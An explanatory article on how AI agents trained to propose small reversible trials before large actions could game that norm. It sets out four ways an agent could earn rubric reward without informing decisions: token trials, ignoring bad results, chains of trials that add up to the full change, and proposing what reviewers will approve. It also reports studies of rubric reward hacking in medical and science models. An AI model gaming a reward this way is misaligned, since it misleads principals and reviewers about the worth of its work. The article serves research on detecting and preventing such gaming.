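# How AI agents could game a rule to propose small reversible trials first

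## What is a small reversible trial, and why train an AI agent to propose one?

A small reversible trial is a limited action that you can undo, taken to learn whether a larger action is wise. For example, a shop chain considering a price rise might first raise prices in two branches for a month. The larger action, in this case raising prices in every branch, is the *scaled action*. AI agents now also face the choice of whether to run a trial first. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses its own steps as it works through a task, reading files, running code, sending messages and changing records. A developer can train an agent to follow the *trial norm*, the habit of proposing a small reversible trial before taking a scaled action.

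The agent acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation whose task it is carrying out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, uses the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests count but who give no orders. A *reviewer* decides whether the proposed trial, and later the scaled action, goes ahead. The reviewer may be the principal, an employee of the principal or another program. An *evaluator* (a person, a program or a model) scores the agent's behaviour in training or in an audit, and the scores given in training shape what the agent tends to do later.

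The norm is meant for an agent that obeys. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. The assistant was trying to obey, but it carried out the wrong reading of the request, quickly and completely. The same mistake is worse at the scale of an organisation. When a manager sends a mistaken instruction to three hundred clerks, it takes effect slowly and unevenly, because some clerks ask what it means, others notice that the first results look odd, and a few carry on in the old way for weeks. An agent can apply the instruction identically to every record in one afternoon, so the first complaint arrives after the work is finished. Safeguards against disobedient agents don't help here, but a trial does, because somebody can check the first cases before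 the agent handles the rest.

A small reversible trial has limits even when everyone is honest. Any mistake still harms the people in the first cases. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a newspaper, have no small version that anyone could take back. Reversibility also comes in degrees. An office can correct a wrong payment in a day, but it cannot undo the month a family spent without the money. A trial can reasonably be called reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state without more expense or effort than the principal would accept. Keeping the trial small then limits the harm that nobody can repair.

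### How training produces the habit

Developers teach agents many such habits through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, often in a simulated workplace, and an evaluator scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make actions like those that scored well more likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. A program can easily check whether code passes its tests, but it can't so easily check whether a proposed trial was a good idea. For that, a developer would probably use a *rubric*, a checklist that a second model, the judge, applies to the record of what the agent did.

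A rubric for the trial norm might award one point each for proposing a trial before the scaled action, keeping the sample small, describing how to undo the trial and naming something to measure. The total is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, which here is a principal who makes better decisions. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without achieving what the designers want. For example, an agent could collect all four points by proposing a trial whose result nobody would ever act on.

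A developer can also start from a written rule. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes deliberative alignment, in which researchers show the model a text of half a page to a page, collect its runs on the training tasks, and keep only those where both the outcome and the reasoning are good. Good reasoning here includes reasoning about the rule, so the evaluator can consider the agent's reasons for choosing a proposal as well as the proposal itself. However, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls deliberative alignment helpful but incomplete, and acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

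### What developers ask of their agents

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, under the heading "Control and communicate side effects", OpenAI tells its models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action in proportion to the objective. Models should favour approaches that disturb people little and are easy to reverse, and should prefer steps they can undo themselves to steps the user would have to undo. OpenAI suggests that before an irreversible step, a model should back up the current state, complete a successful dry run (a rehearsal without live effects) and write down how to reverse or repair the effects.

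A related principle requires the model and the user to agree on a scope of autonomy: which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must stop for approval. OpenAI warns that if the scope is so narrow that the user must confirm trivial actions, the user may start confirming everything out of habit. This warning matters for any scheme built on approvals.

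These rules call for reversibility, but not for trials as such. In OpenAI's worked example, a user wants the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional email. In the approved answer, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. That is sensible and easy to undo, but the assistant still handles the whole mailbox at once, without using the results of a first batch to decide about the rest. A trial would be to archive one month of promotional email, wait two weeks, count how many messages the user went back for, and only then decide about the other five months. A dry run also falls short of a trial, because it can test whether the deletion script works but not whether the user will miss the messages.

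In the 2026 essay, OpenAI also lists avoiding irreversible actions and favouring reversible approaches as considerations for its models to balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively. It calls such lists "decision rubrics", meaning guidance for the model rather than a checklist for scoring it.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec, organised around five values. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new edition also moved the side-effects principle from "root" level, which no user or developer can override, to user level, where a user can set it aside by explicitly saying so. The blogger thezvi, who quotes this line of the changelog in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but allows that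 it may make little practical difference.

Other parts of the new text are firmer. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the two latest editions, a model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The duty to treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, stays at root level. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example of a rule for when to halt, in which a model may pay a supplier's recurring bills of under $5,000 without asking but must stop if the supplier's bank details change. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the changelog. None of the three articles lists a new duty to run a trial.

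The change of rank matters in the case the trial norm is meant for. If a manager writes "apply this to everything tonight", that explicit instruction would probably override a user-level default, even though the manager may be mistaken. An agent with a trained habit of *proposing* a trial could still suggest one without defying the instruction, because the manager remains free to decline.

It is hard to say how well agents follow the existing guidance. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, percentage compliance was in the mid-to-high 80s for the later GPT-5 models, but the tests covered text-only conversations and left agents for future work. They therefore didn't measure whether an agent with access to live records picks the reversible step.

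Askell and colleagues at Anthropic generally prefer cultivating judgment to imposing rules. They reserve firm rules mainly for cases where errors are serious enough to make predictability essential, or where individual judgment may not be robust enough. Changing every record in an organisation looks like such a case, which supports a firm rule to propose a small trial first. They also write that humanity need not get everything right in the transition to powerful AI but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". That passage is about civilisation and doesn't instruct anyone to run trials, but the rule applies similar reasoning to a single office.

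Their account of training also contains a counterargument. A model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that does not serve the person, may generalise this into caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. An agent rewarded for proposing unnecessary trials could plausibly learn much the same thing.

### A benefits office with 200,000 claims

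A hypothetical benefits office decides 200,000 claims a year. It asks every claimant for payslips and waits for them to arrive. An AI agent working for the office proposes taking each claimant's income from tax records instead. This could get claimants their money sooner, but if the tax records are out of date, the office will pay many of them the wrong amount.

Suppose the office values success at +100 units and failure at −100, and estimates a 0.7 chance of success. Making the change everywhere at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 units, compared with zero for changing nothing. An agent that maximised expected value and had no option to run a trial would make the change, and three times in ten the office would lose 100 units. A trial is worth running if it prevents more loss, on average, than it causes.

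The office is the principal and its operations manager is the reviewer. The claimants are third parties. A good proposal from the agent might look like this:

| Part of the proposal | What the agent proposes |
|---|---|
| Sample | Decide 2,000 new claims, drawn at random, from tax records. Decide another 2,000, also drawn at random, in the old way. |
| Duration | Eight weeks: four to take in the claims and four to check the decisions. |
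| Measure | The share of wrong decisions in each group, and the median number of days from claim to decision. |
| Decision rule | Adopt the change if the new process adds fewer than 1.5 percentage points of error and saves at least five days. Otherwise keep the old process. |
| Way back | Keep the old process running for everyone else. Decide any wrong trial claim again within ten working days, pay any shortfall and let claimants keep any overpayment. The manager can stop the trial on any day. |

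Claimants in the trial group still send their payslips, but the decision does not wait for them. Caseworkers later use the payslips to check all 4,000 decisions, without knowing which process produced each one. The random draw matters because an agent that chose the claimants itself could pick people with one employer and a steady wage. Tax records are nearly always right for those people, so the result would be weak evidence about people with irregular hours.

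The sample is only 1% of the year's claims but is large enough to be useful. If the old process gets 5% of claims wrong, comparing two groups of 2,000 gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of about 0.7 percentage points for the difference between them. The office could then usually tell a harmless change from one that adds three percentage points to the error rate. With only 50 claims in each group, the standard error would be more than four points, too large to distinguish the two reliably.

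The *decision rule* specifies, before the trial, which results lead to which action. Here, the manager knows what would count against the change before anyone has a disappointing number to explain away. The evaluator can also compare the rule with what the office later does.

An agent rewarded for proposing small reversible trials could game the norm in four ways. It might propose a *token trial*, a test whose result could not change the decision, such as two days on fifty easy claims. It might run a sound trial and then recommend the full change whatever the result. It might build a *trial chain*, winning separate approval for one district after another until all 200,000 claims run on the new process. Or it might propose the trial the manager is most likely to approve instead of the one that would best inform the manager's decision.

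## What makes a trial worth running?

A trial is useful if it leads to a better decision. The *value of a trial* is how much better the principal's decision is expected to be with the trial's result than without it, not counting the time and resources the trial uses. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed this way of valuing evidence in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), as did Ronald Howard in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI assistants that must decide whether to ask the user a question, and the same calculation works for trials. It takes the expected payoff of the best action after each possible result, averages these payoffs according to how likely the results are, and subtracts the expected payoff of the action that looks best now.

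If the benefits office makes the change everywhere at once, it has a 0.7 chance of gaining 100 units and a 0.3 chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 40. If the manager knew the outcome beforehand, the office would go ahead only in the seven cases out of ten where the change helps, for an average gain of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 units. The difference of 30 units is the *expected value of perfect information*, and no trial of this change can be worth more.

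Real trials are sometimes wrong, so their value is an *expected value of sample information*. Suppose a trial passes 80% of the changes that would succeed and fails 80% of those that wouldn't. After a failed trial, the chance that the change would succeed drops from 0.70 to 0.37. Going ahead would then lose 26 units on average, so the manager keeps the old process. After a pass, the manager goes ahead. Across both results, the office gains an average of 0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 100 = 50 units, where 0.56 is the chance of a correct pass and 0.06 the chance of a mistaken one. This is 10 units more than it would average without the trial, so the trial is worth 10 units.

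A trial that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the manager would make the change whatever the trial showed. Even after a failed trial, the change would still have a 61% chance of success, and going ahead would still be worth 22 units.

The 80% trial also leaves the manager's plan unchanged most of the time, because the manager was already going to go ahead and the trial passes in 62% of cases. It is worth running because it would change the plan in the other 38%. An evaluator who sees only a passed trial followed by full deployment therefore can't tell whether the trial was useful without knowing what the manager would have done after a failure.

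### Information gain is a different quantity

*Information gain* is how much a trial is expected to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the result affects any decision. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The office starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the change would succeed.

| How often the trial is right | Information gain (bits) | Value of the trial (units) |
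|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 20 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 30 |

Information gain rises once the trial is more accurate than a coin toss, but the trial's value stays at zero until it is right 70% of the time. Above that, the value rises by one unit for each additional percentage point.

A trial that gives more information can also be worth less. Suppose the agent tries the new process only on the hardest claims, from people with several employers and irregular hours. A process that would fail in general never passes this test, so a pass shows that the process would succeed. But a process that would succeed in general passes only 55% of the time. After a failed test the chance of success is 0.51, and the manager still goes ahead. This trial has an information gain of 0.27 bits, more than the 80% trial, but it is worth nothing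 because neither result changes the manager's decision.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that can ask clarifying questions before they answer an ambiguous one. Its method, REVOIR, estimates how much a clarifying question would improve the final answer. With one of the language models tested, methods that instead aimed to reduce uncertainty about what the user meant were about as accurate as REVOIR, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

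The flat stretch at the top of the table is an example of an old result in economics. Radner and Stiglitz argued in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, the first small amount of information adds nothing to a decision. Chade and Schlee (2000) point out in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that useful information must then bring increasing returns over some range. This result depends partly on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024) shows in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. Even so, the office can't assume that a trial at a tenth of the cost will bring a tenth of the benefit. A rule that rewards agents for keeping trials small could lead them to propose trials too small to be worth anything.

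A very small budget can also change whom a trial should include. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, modelled a pilot study in which a test of statistical significance decides whether a larger study follows. With a large budget, the best pilot uses a sample that matches the whole population. With a very small one, the best pilot takes everyone from a single subgroup, because chance variation is then the main problem. The right subgroup depends on how large an effect the designer expects there, how well that effect predicts the effect elsewhere and how much recruitment costs. This weakens the case for drawing claims at random when the budget is very small, although an office that can check 4,000 claims probably has a large enough budget to do so. It doesn't justify picking easy claims, because the subgroup most likely to produce a pass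 may not be the one that leads to the best outcomes.

### Which measures of information fit a decision?

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, worked out when a measure of information matches the value of news in some decision. A measure is a formula that takes a person's beliefs before and after a piece of news and returns a number. It is "valid" if there is at least one decision for which that number equals the benefit of the news. The benefit is the payoff from the action that looks best after the news, minus the payoff from the action that looked best before it, with both judged by the later belief.

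They proved that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

- News that leaves the belief unchanged scores zero.
- No piece of news scores less than zero.
- For any two sources of news, the expected total score is the same whichever source comes first.

The condition about order excludes some natural ways to score a trial, such as the straight-line distance between the manager's old and new beliefs. No decision has that distance, or any other measure that behaves as a true distance, as its value of information.

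Information gain does correspond to a decision, that of a forecaster who must state a probability for each outcome and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. Any change of belief helps this forecaster, because it changes the best forecast. The benefits manager has only two actions, so a change of belief helps only if it crosses the point at which the better action switches. In Frankel and Kamenica's example, the switch is at a probability of 0.5, so news that moves the belief from 0.49 to 0.9 is valuable, but news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is not. The office's switching point is also 0.5, since a success gains as much as a failure loses, and the move from 0.49 to 0.9 would be worth 80 units to the office.

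Frankel and Kamenica show that when there are only two possible states of the world, as here, information gain is a weighted sum of the news's value across two-action decisions with every possible switching point, with the most weight on the extreme ones. So the 0.02 bits from the 60% trial would be useful to somebody. If the office lost 200 units from a failed change instead of 100, it would need a two-thirds chance of success before going ahead. A failed 60% trial, which lowers the chance to 0.61, would then stop the change, and the trial would be worth 8 units. To work out a trial's value, an evaluator therefore needs to know its design, what the principal stands to gain or lose, and what the principal believed beforehand.

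### Why the values of separate trials do not simply add

Suppose the office runs two 60% trials whose errors are independent. If both fail, the chance of success is 0.509, barely above one half, so the manager still goes ahead. Two trials are therefore worth nothing, just as one is. If the office runs three, all of them fail about 11% of the time. The chance of success is then 0.41, and the manager keeps the old process because going ahead would lose 18 units on average. Any other combination of results leaves the plan unchanged. Three trials together are therefore worth 2 units, although each is worth zero on its own.

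Good trials can have the opposite problem, because together they can be worth less than the sum of their separate values. Two independent 80% trials are worth 10 units each but only 16.4 together. If one passes and the other fails, the results cancel out and the manager goes ahead as originally planned. The second trial is therefore useful only when the first has failed, since a pass might then let a good change go ahead.

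The values do add when each is based on the beliefs held just before that trial. This follows from Frankel and Kamenica's condition about order. Before the office runs any of the three identical 60% trials, the first two each have an expected value of zero and the last has an expected value of 2 units. The last trial's value then depends on the earlier results. It is worth about 9 units if the first two both fail, which happens 22% of the time, and nothing if either passes.

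An evaluator who judged each 60% trial separately would reject all three. Agents that look only one step ahead have the same difficulty. *NeuronSifter* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among possible brain interventions and looks several steps ahead, so it can choose measurements that are useful only in combination. Looking ahead makes sense only if the later measurements will happen, so an agent that defends a weak trial as the beginning of a series should describe the rest of the series and what it would cost.

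### Keeping the way back open

The calculation so far assumes that the office loses the full 100 units if the change fails. Suppose instead that the office would discover the failure within a few months and could return to payslips, for a total loss of 20 units. Going ahead at once is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64 units rather than 40, so the ability to go back is worth 24 units.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why the ability to go back has value, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper. When people expect to learn more later, an irreversible step has an extra disadvantage because it prevents them from using what they learn. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average payoff. But the value depends on the learning. If the office kept the old process available but never checked the new one for errors, it would never know to go back, and the 24 units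 would disappear.

A trial is also less necessary when the change is easy to reverse. If a failed change loses only 20 units, perfect information adds 6 units instead of 30. The 80% trial adds nothing, because the change is worth making even if the trial fails, when a 0.37 chance of gaining 100 still outweighs a 0.63 chance of losing 20. Trials are most useful before scaled actions that would be hard to undo, but the trial itself should be easy to undo. If the office had to dismiss its caseworkers to run the trial, a bad result would come too late for the manager to keep the old process.

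Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observed a similar pattern. In one version of their test, the assistant's answer ended the conversation, while in another the user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible. It also needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods they compared on the same small language model. REVOIR often rated asking first as no better than answering immediately and accepting a correction.

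### Can AI agents tell which facts matter?

An agent can propose a valuable trial only if it recognises which unknown facts bear on the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Ask2Decide that tests this. The agent asks questions instead of running trials, but it similarly has a limited chance to find things out before it commits to a plan.

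The benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent receives a short request and a set of incomplete records. An operator knows the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't learn them all by asking "any other constraints?". The agent knows that its initial plan will count.

Optimisation software gives each plan a loss between 0, for the best possible plan, and 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. It also calculates the *regret* of each missing fact. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact doesn't know whether it faces the problem with that fact or the problem without it. The software takes the larger of each plan's losses in the two problems, and the regret is the smallest of these across all plans. If one plan is best in both problems, the regret is zero and the agent didn't need to ask. Regret describes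 the worst case, whereas the value of a trial is an average. Regret can therefore be calculated without probabilities, but this means it gives an unlikely fact as much weight as a likely one.

One task involves shared rides in two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.353. Tang and colleagues match many such facts with *twins*, which have the same form but leave the best plan unchanged. The twin here is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important.

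As with the 60% trials, the importance of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent has every other fact, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline falls to 0.007, while the regret for a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from zero to 0.141. A fact can also affect the payoff without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so the manufacturer would gain nothing by asking about it.

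Three of the four models learned 39–52% of the facts that could change the plan and 32–41% of the twins before submitting their initial plans. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked an average of 0.6 questions per task and learned almost nothing. The preference for useful facts disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on any of the smaller ones, and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

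Poor planning doesn't explain this, because GPT-6.1 Sol's initial plans had an average loss of only 0.03 across all 43 tasks when it received every fact at the start, compared with 0.60 when it had to ask. The gaps between useful facts and twins are less certain, because each model attempted each task only once and the statistical ranges overlap. The operator was also simulated, although Tang and colleagues had calibrated it on 79 sessions with people.

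The benchmark didn't reward questions for looking careful, so the result is better evidence of a lack of skill than of reward hacking. But that lack of skill makes reward hacking harder to identify, because an agent that proposes a worthless trial may have learned that worthless trials score well, or it may not know which trials would help.

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2026) tested agents that could run experiments in a simulated financial market. Each agent had to soften a crash either by making an indebted trader sell half its holdings in advance or by placing a standing offer to buy. Some agents could first try both options on a laboratory copy of the market. The simulator then carried out both on another copy with different random events, so the researchers knew exactly how much any agent that chose the worse one had lost.

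They measured the value of experimentation as the reduction in this loss. For Luna, the only model with complete results in the main study, the average loss fell from 8.9 to 3.8 units over 24 new markets. It was 6.5 in a placebo condition, where Luna had the same experimental tools but every experiment returned the same results from an unrelated market. The advantage of real experiments over the placebo was 2.7 units, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 6.3, so they couldn't establish that results about the particular market helped. Some of the benefit may have come from general information about crashes or from using the tools. Without the placebo, an evaluator would probably have credited the experimental results with the whole improvement.

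### When no trial should be run

A trial can have negative value only after its cost is subtracted, because the principal is free to ignore the result. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves that, for laboratory measurements, a researcher who chooses the best available follow-up can be sure of not ending up worse off only if "no measurement" is one of the choices. Dong and colleagues build this option into their assistant, which stops asking questions when none is worth more than the burden it puts on the user. In 18 of 20 test conditions, the assistant did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative.

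Delay is often a trial's biggest drawback. Suppose the gains or losses from the office's change would build up evenly over two years, after which new legislation replaces the whole system. With the 80% trial, the office expects 50 units if it loses no time. An eight-week trial uses up about 8% of the two years, leaving 46 units, which is still better than the 40 from going ahead immediately. A six-month trial leaves only 37.5. Even if the trial has no other drawbacks, the office should go straight ahead if the result would take more than about 21 weeks to arrive.

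A trial is also pointless if the office is already confident enough. If the office puts the chance of success above 0.8, that chance stays above one half even after it fails a trial that is right 80% of the time, so the manager still goes ahead. A trial is equally pointless if the manager has promised the minister the change and can't withdraw. And if the office can reverse the full change as easily as it could run a trial, it will usually do better to make the change, watch for errors and correct them.

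The rule to propose a trial first therefore needs an exception. An agent should be able to recommend immediate action, or no action, and explain why a trial wouldn't help. If training rewards only proposing a trial, the agent will learn to propose one even when it wouldn't help.

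## Why would an agent learn the form of the rule and miss its purpose?

Training strengthens whatever behavior the evaluator rewards, and the evaluator can reward only what it can check. A judge model can easily check that a proposal contains a trial, but it has a harder time checking whether the result could change the manager's decision, because the proposal may not mention the stakes or what the manager already believes.

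### How training comes to favour the cheaper proposal

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same task and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the spread of scores in the group. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

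Suppose the benefits agent writes eight proposals for the switch to tax records, and the judge uses the four-point rubric described earlier: propose a trial, keep it small, explain how to undo it and name something to measure. Four proposals describe the full trial, with 4,000 claims drawn at random. The other four describe token two-day trials on fifty easy claims. If the judge gives all eight full marks, training won't favor either kind.

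If the judge decides in one case that 4,000 claims is not small, that proposal scores three and the other seven score four. After the algorithm's adjustment, the three-point proposal gets −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. The token trials therefore average +0.38 and the full trials average −0.38, so training makes the token trials more likely. Because the algorithm divides by the spread, losing a tenth of a point would have had the same effect as losing a whole one. If the judge often makes decisions like this, the agent will gradually stop proposing the full trial.

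Token trials are also easier for a model to produce reliably. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained to give medical advice, explains why this matters when a reward adds up separate criteria. Correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care may earn the same reward as reminding the patient to drink water. The model often misjudges the urgency but almost never gets the reminder wrong, so the reminder is the easier way to earn reward. This argument is about what the reward favours, and it doesn't prove that training will always produce that behaviour.

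A sound trial similarly needs a large enough sample, a fair comparison and a decision rule that suits the office's stakes. The agent can get any of these wrong without wanting to deceive anybody. It may lack the skill to get them right, since models in the planning benchmark described earlier asked about useless facts nearly as often as useful ones. A reward that doesn't depend on whether a trial is informative gives the agent no reason to learn that skill.

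### Four things the reward can leave unchecked

The *power* of a trial is the chance it will detect a difference large enough to matter. The four-point rubric doesn't measure power, so a token trial can score as well as a sound one, or better.

The judge also scores the proposal before the trial has produced a result. An agent can run an excellent trial, find that errors have doubled, and still recommend the full change without losing any reward. Agents sometimes neglect evidence even when nothing rewards them for it, and this training would not correct the habit.

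If the judge sees one proposal at a time, nobody keeps a running total. Each trial in the benefits office puts 2,000 claims through the new process, so a hundred trials would cover the year's 200,000 claims. At four points each, those hundred proposals would earn 400 points, while one genuine trial followed by a decision would earn four. An evaluator who simply added up the scores would reward the agent for building a trial chain.

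A developer might try to solve these problems by rewarding the agent only when a human reviewer approves the trial. That works only if the reviewer can form an independent view. A manager who wants the change to go ahead, and who knows only what the agent has written about the trial, may approve an easy trial more readily than a demanding one. The agent would then learn what this manager tends to approve.

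No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to follow this rule and then measured whether its trials informed a decision. These four forms of gaming are therefore inferred from how such rewards work. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers used rubrics to train models to answer medical and scientific questions, then compared the answers that earned reward with those that stronger judges accepted.

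### What happened to models trained on rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on open-ended questions, each with its own rubric. They trained separately for medicine and science, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run for each field and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in another. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models from different companies graded the new answers against the same rubrics. These grades did not affect the training.

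The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
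| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge run in medicine, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the panel thought the answers didn't do. The true share may be higher, because a credit counted as deserved if even one panel member agreed with it. The training score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Two larger models trained with the weak judge in medicine showed the same pattern.

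Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but that check used answers from the untrained model. Training then made the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that the judge wrongly accepted. A developer who tests a judge on ordinary trial proposals could likewise overestimate how accurate it will be once an agent has trained against it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer had left unstated or unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A judge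 checking a trial proposal for a decision rule might make a similar mistake by accepting a promise to "review the results carefully before expanding", even though the promise doesn't specify any result that would stop the expansion.

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. In the strong-judge medical run, the panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

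The contents of the rubrics suggest why. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 9% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 28% to 43% for those that reward including something, but fell slightly, from 52% to 50%, for those that check truth or forbid something.

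The four-point rubric for trials has the same weakness. An agent can earn three of the points by including a suitable sentence, and the fourth rewards a small sample, which can make the trial less informative, so even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give full marks to a token trial.

Mahmoud and colleagues found one warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but it wouldn't add a missing criterion to the rubric.

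This is good evidence that training against a rubric can produce the form of a good answer without the substance, but it has limits. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and the models on the panel may share some of the training judges' blind spots. The rubrics' contents correlate with the worse answers but may not have caused them. The trained models also wrote single answers, whereas an agent proposing a trial would act over many steps.

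### Can better scoring fix it?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up criteria. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. The model's score on detailed rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one example, the trained model wrote more than 2,000 characters before telling the user to call an ambulance.

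The proposed repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, and each group has a failure clause that cancels the credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Suppose a group contains three criteria worth one point each. Ordinary addition would give a point for each criterion met, but grouping gives three points for meeting all three and nothing otherwise. If the model meets each of the other two criteria 20% of the time, independently of each other, meeting the third adds only 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 points on average. If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, the third adds 2.43. The model therefore gains little from meeting easy criteria while it fails the hard ones.

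With ProRubric, appropriateness was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the score on the detailed rubrics was also slightly higher. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them or adding failure clauses gave 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and then give a single score worked about as well as ProRubric, at 36.7. Limiting answer length left appropriateness at 27.1, so long-windedness alone doesn't explain the damage.

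However, 36.8 is well below the untrained model's 54.1. The reward still adds up the groups, so the model can earn more by writing more, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Grouping the original criteria also helped much less in science than in medicine.

For trials, a developer could group the rubric's criteria for the sample, the comparison and the decision rule, so that a good plan for undoing the trial couldn't make up for a missing decision rule. This would help only with things the rubric mentions. If no criterion requires a large enough sample, a token trial can meet every criterion in the group.

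The same study describes a way to look for such gaps before training that takes little effort. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Under ordinary addition, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rephrasing an answer changed the score by about one point. A developer could delete the decision rule from a good trial proposal and see whether the score falls.

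In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out some of the rubric's criteria, typically 30% or 50%, at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on the same shortcut earning reward every time. They scored all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, which kept the scores comparable. They used a weaker judge for training and a stronger one to check the results.

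With no criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score for the largest model in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, where no model size gained more than 3. Dropping criteria made little difference to the peak scores and mainly helped by slowing the decline afterwards. In science, the largest model lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 with none dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

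Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a plan for undoing the trial, and the algorithm drops each with a 50% chance, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together. Their method always keeps at least three criteria, so it could remove only one from the four-point rubric. It also can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

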